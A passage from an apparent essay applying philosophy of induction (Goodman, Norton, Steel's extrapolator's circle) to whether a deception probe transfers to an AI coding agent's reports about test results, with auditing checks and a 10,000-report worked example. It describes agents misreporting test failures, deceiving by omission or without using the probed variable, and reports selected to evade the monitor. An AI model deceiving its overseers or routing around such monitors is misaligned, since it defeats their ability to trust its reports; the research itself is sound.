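Goodman's own solution is that we are entitled to prefer "green" to "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. This suits an instrumentalist, since it doesn't require any claim about which properties are natural. But an auditor often has to choose between conflicting hypotheses such as "high scores mean the answer is dishonest" and "high scores mean the model is following an instruction to say something false". Both use familiar terms. If both also fit the record and neither is better entrenched, Goodman's theory doesn't allow us to project either. Entrenchment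 also reflects how people have described the world, and a model's activations may not be organised around the same words.

W. V. Quine's answer was that green is a natural kind and grue isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes a natural kind as a grouping that doesn't depend on humans, such as a chemical element, and reports the view that the existence of such kinds justifies scientific inferences. A realist about probes could say that lies form a kind inside the model because they all involve the same variable. If so, we could reasonably expect the probe to work on lies unlike any tested so far. However, the auditor's main evidence that lies form such a kind is that the probe has transferred to new data, and it might have done so by detecting something else, such as the instruction to lie.

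### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, thinks the search for a general rule is a mistake. He compares two inferences that have exactly the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists confidently report the melting points of elements from a few samples, but the inference about wax is fragile.

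The difference comes from facts about bismuth and wax. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons. (Even elements have exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points.) In Norton's view, facts like these justify inductions, and they hold only in particular domains, hence the slogan "All induction is local". A rule that allowed inductions only about natural kinds wouldn't replace these facts, because we have no general account of what the natural kinds are. In practice, scientists take natural kinds from the central terms of their current theories.

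So far, a probe's success on one kind of deception seems to be weak evidence that it will work on another. Probes fitted on one kind sometimes rank another kind backwards, scoring honest statements as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Generalizing across topics has better support, because changing the topic usually makes little difference to a probe's performance. An auditor whose probe works on reports about Python programs therefore has fairly good reason to trust it on reports about Rust programs, if the agent, the format and the agent's reasons to lie stay the same. There is no comparable support for assuming that a probe that works on lies a model is instructed to tell will also work on lies it tells for its own purposes.

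Norton's view doesn't simply favour the realist, because the fact that licenses an induction need not be about a variable in the model. The instrumentalist's bound of 5 per cent also depends on the fact that someone drew the 60 tasks at random. Norton makes a similar point about controlled trials, where the way researchers assigned people to groups licenses the conclusion.

Norton also holds that the facts justify an induction whether or not the scientist knows about them. So if the agent used one honesty variable everywhere, the auditor's inference would be good even if nobody knew this. An auditor who has to defend the decision to a company will find Norton's practical advice more useful, which is that we can control the risk of an induction by investigating the facts that are supposed to justify it.

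*The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to Norton, objects that the main disputes about induction are really about its proper standards and aims. This point applies to audits too, since two auditors could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about whether a 10 per cent chance that the probe fails is acceptable. The answer depends partly on how much harm a missed lie would do, which is a question for both realists and instrumentalists.

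### The extrapolator's circle

How could an auditor investigate a setting in which nobody has labelled anything? The philosopher Daniel Steel calls a general form of this problem the extrapolator's circle. Scientists study rats to learn about humans because they can learn only so much from humans directly. To justify the inference, they need to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant causal respects. But if they knew enough about humans to establish that, they might not need to study rats.

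Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts Steel's main example. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, cause cancer in rats but did not appear to do so in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but this correlation could have another cause, and a controlled experiment on people would be unethical. The problem is to work out whether humans respond to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

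Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which the poison causes cancer in an animal, then compare the animal with humans only at the steps where an important difference is likely. The first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers also found the same type of mutation in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore conclude that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, without observing the whole process in a living person. A late step can be especially informative, because differences at earlier steps may show up there.

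*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares this strategy with three others, including enumerative induction, which is close to the instrumentalist's reliance on a track record. It argues that extrapolations are more reliable when they establish more directly that the mechanisms are similar. This supports the realist's general approach, but only for realists who have compared the mechanisms.

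Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, argues that the circle is a matter of degree. The more a researcher learns about the target in order to justify an extrapolation, the less the original evidence contributes to the conclusion. If the auditor labels 500 coding reports and tests the probe on them, its earlier successes hardly matter, but they still matter a good deal if the auditor labels only 20. Khosrowi counts an extrapolation as successful only if the original evidence remains relevant, because otherwise there was little point in collecting it. An auditor who can get 500 labelled reports needn't mind if the original evidence becomes redundant, since those reports are better than any extrapolation, but the problem remains for an auditor who can't get them.

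### Checks that need no labels

The auditor has one advantage over Steel's scientists. Rats and humans have different livers, but the same network, with the same weights, produced both the labelled data and the coding reports. The auditor can record and change any activation in the new setting. But the same weights can carry out different computations on different inputs, so the auditor still has to find out which computations the network uses to write the reports.

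The simplest check is to count the reports the probe flags. If it flags 4 per cent of them and the auditor is confident that no more than 1 per cent are dishonest, at least three quarters of the flags must be false alarms, even if the auditor can't tell which ones.

Another check is to make changes to a report that shouldn't affect the probe's score. The auditor can replace "two tests failed" with "two tests did not pass", or translate the report into French, and see whether the score stays roughly the same. A large shift in the score would suggest that the probe is sensitive to something other than honesty. Deciding which changes shouldn't matter takes some judgement, but much less than deciding whether a report is a lie.

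The auditor can also compare two honesty probes fitted on data from different sources. When they disagree about a report, one of them is wrong. If they disagree about 30 per cent of reports, their error rates add up to at least 30 per cent, so at least one probe has an error rate of 15 per cent or more. Agreement is less informative, because both probes could have learned the same misleading cue.

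All these checks are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. The impossibility proof shows why, since any set of unlabelled reports can be labelled in a way that makes the probe do badly. But the proof concerns methods that only observe the target. An auditor can also intervene, and Joshi and colleagues illustrate why that could matter with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't show which one it is, but a magnet will.

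To apply comparative process tracing to a probe, researchers might start in a setting with labels and find out which parts of the model write to the honesty direction, which later parts read from it, and how these affect what the model says. The auditor would then check whether the same parts do the same things when the agent writes a report. The late steps would be the most useful to compare. For instance, the auditor could take a run in which several tests failed, push the agent's activations towards honesty while it writes its report, and count how many failures the agent mentions. If the count rises to match the log, and doesn't rise in runs where no tests failed, the direction probably does something similar in coding reports to what it does in the labelled setting.

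This would give the realist a reason to think λ is small without relying on labelled lies from the target. But it would be hard to do, because researchers would first have to trace the mechanism in the labelled setting, and the steering experiments so far fall well short of that. Even then, if the labels marked role-playing rather than lying, researchers would have traced the mechanism for role-playing.

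### An audit of 10,000 reports

If the company goes ahead, the agent might write 10,000 reports in the first month, of which 50 are dishonest, though nobody would know this yet. In earlier settings, the probe caught 80 per cent of dishonest answers and flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. The table compares the results if the probe works equally well on the reports with the results if it flags 1 per cent of them regardless of honesty.

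| | Works as before | Doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest reports flagged | 40 | 0 or 1 |
| Honest reports flagged | about 100 | about 100 |
| Share of flagged reports that are dishonest | 29% | 0.5% |
| Dishonest reports missed | 10 | about 50 |
| Share of unflagged reports that are dishonest | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Most of the probe's alarms are false even in the good case, so neither a realist nor an instrumentalist should conclude from an alarm alone that the agent lied. Both would advise comparing the flagged report with the log. Smith and colleagues think a deception detector with any signal at all would be useful for this sort of purpose.

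Checking alarms also produces labels, which quickly show whether the probe's alarms are reliable. The chance that the first 20 flagged reports will all be honest is about 0.1 per cent if the probe works as before, and about 90 per cent if it doesn't carry over. The company can therefore start with little justification for trusting the alarms and soon acquire some, as long as a false alarm takes up only an hour of somebody's time. If an alarm automatically shut down the agent, the company would need better evidence in advance.

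Instrumentalists and realists can disagree about whether the log shows that the probe was wrong. Suppose all the tests passed, but the agent misreads the results, believes that two failed, and reports that all passed. If the probe flags the report as deceptive, an instrumentalist who uses it to predict mismatches with the log will record a false alarm, because the report matches the log. A realist might say that the probe correctly detected an attempt to deceive, and would look for other signs of what the agent believed, perhaps in its reasoning or later actions. This could reveal a dangerous agent that tried to lie but happened to tell the truth. A realist could also use this explanation to excuse every false alarm, and so should say beforehand what further evidence would count as a sign of attempted deception.

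**When the probe doesn't flag a report.** Missed reports are much harder to check for than false alarms. Suppose someone examines 600 unflagged reports and finds no dishonest ones. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share that are dishonest is then about 0.5 per cent. But the share would be this low even if the probe didn't work at all, because dishonest reports are rare. Checking the alarms isn't enough either. A probe whose alarms are nearly all correct might catch most false statements about tests but miss every report that misleads by leaving something out.

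For an instrumentalist, the absence of a flag is evidence of honesty only to the extent that the probe has caught dishonest answers in settings like this one. If nobody drew the earlier settings at random from a group that includes coding reports, the probe's record can't show how strong that evidence is. The sensible policy is to treat an unflagged report as if the probe had never been run on it, and to keep the company's existing checks.

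A realist who has traced the honesty variable in coding reports can conclude a little more from a low score, which then suggests that one known way of lying wasn't at work. But trusting a low score requires that the variable be active in nearly every lie, while trusting a high score requires only that the agent is often lying when the variable is active. A model could have a real honesty variable and still deceive people in ways that don't involve it, including by habit. Finding the variable doesn't rule this out, so the realist should also keep the other checks.

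Instrumentalists and realists differ most in their advice when the company wants to save money, for example by no longer sampling unflagged reports because the probe has flagged nothing for months. An instrumentalist would refuse unless there were a suitable record of the lies the probe had missed. A realist might agree because the probe reads the agent's own honesty variable. The instrumentalist's caution is better justified unless the realist can show that the agent cannot deceive without using that variable.

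Relying on the probe can also change the setting it monitors. Steel gives the example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village, which let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Almost everyone benefited at first, but landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers. This cut poorer villagers' wages and weakened the customs that had tied rich and poor together. Knowing how the village worked before the project wasn't enough to predict how it would work afterwards. Similarly, teams annoyed by the probe's false alarms might rewrite the agent's instructions until the alarms stopped, which would select for reports that don't set off the probe, even when they're dishonest. An instrumentalist should then discount the record from before the change, and a realist should check again whether the agent still uses the variable in the same way.

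**When the company updates the model**, the further training can change what a probe reads, so both views support rerunning the old labelled tests after every update. An instrumentalist can also count updates. If the probe has still worked after each of eight updates, the same formula again gives an upper bound of 31 per cent on its failure rate per update. But this assumes that future updates will be like past ones, which is doubtful if the company changes its training method.

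A realist who asks whether the new model has the same variable needs to say what "the same" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways parts of two models might correspond. They might perform the same function, emerge at a similar point in training, occupy a similar position, interact with other parts in a similar way, or lie in a similar region of the models' weights or activations.

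Some of these can hold without the others. Trott studied attention heads that look from each token to the one before it, in small Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random starting points per size. This attention pattern emerged at about the same stage of training every time, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but the heads' positions varied considerably more than the timing. An updated model starts from the old model's weights, so its parts are more likely to stay where they were. Still, the new model could have an honesty variable that does the same job along a different direction. The old probe would then fail even though the realist was right about the variable.

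This affects what the realist and the instrumentalist should do with the results. If the old tests fail but researchers find the same mechanism along a new direction, a realist can refit the probe and keep some of the confidence that came from tracing the old one. An instrumentalist has a new probe with no record outside its fitting data, and has to build that record from scratch. If instead the probe passes all the old tests but the agent no longer uses the probe's direction when writing reports, an instrumentalist has no particular reason to worry, but a realist does, because the fact that was supposed to justify using the probe on coding reports is no longer true. The company should then go back to checking reports by hand until it has new evidence, even though the probe still passes every test the company can score.
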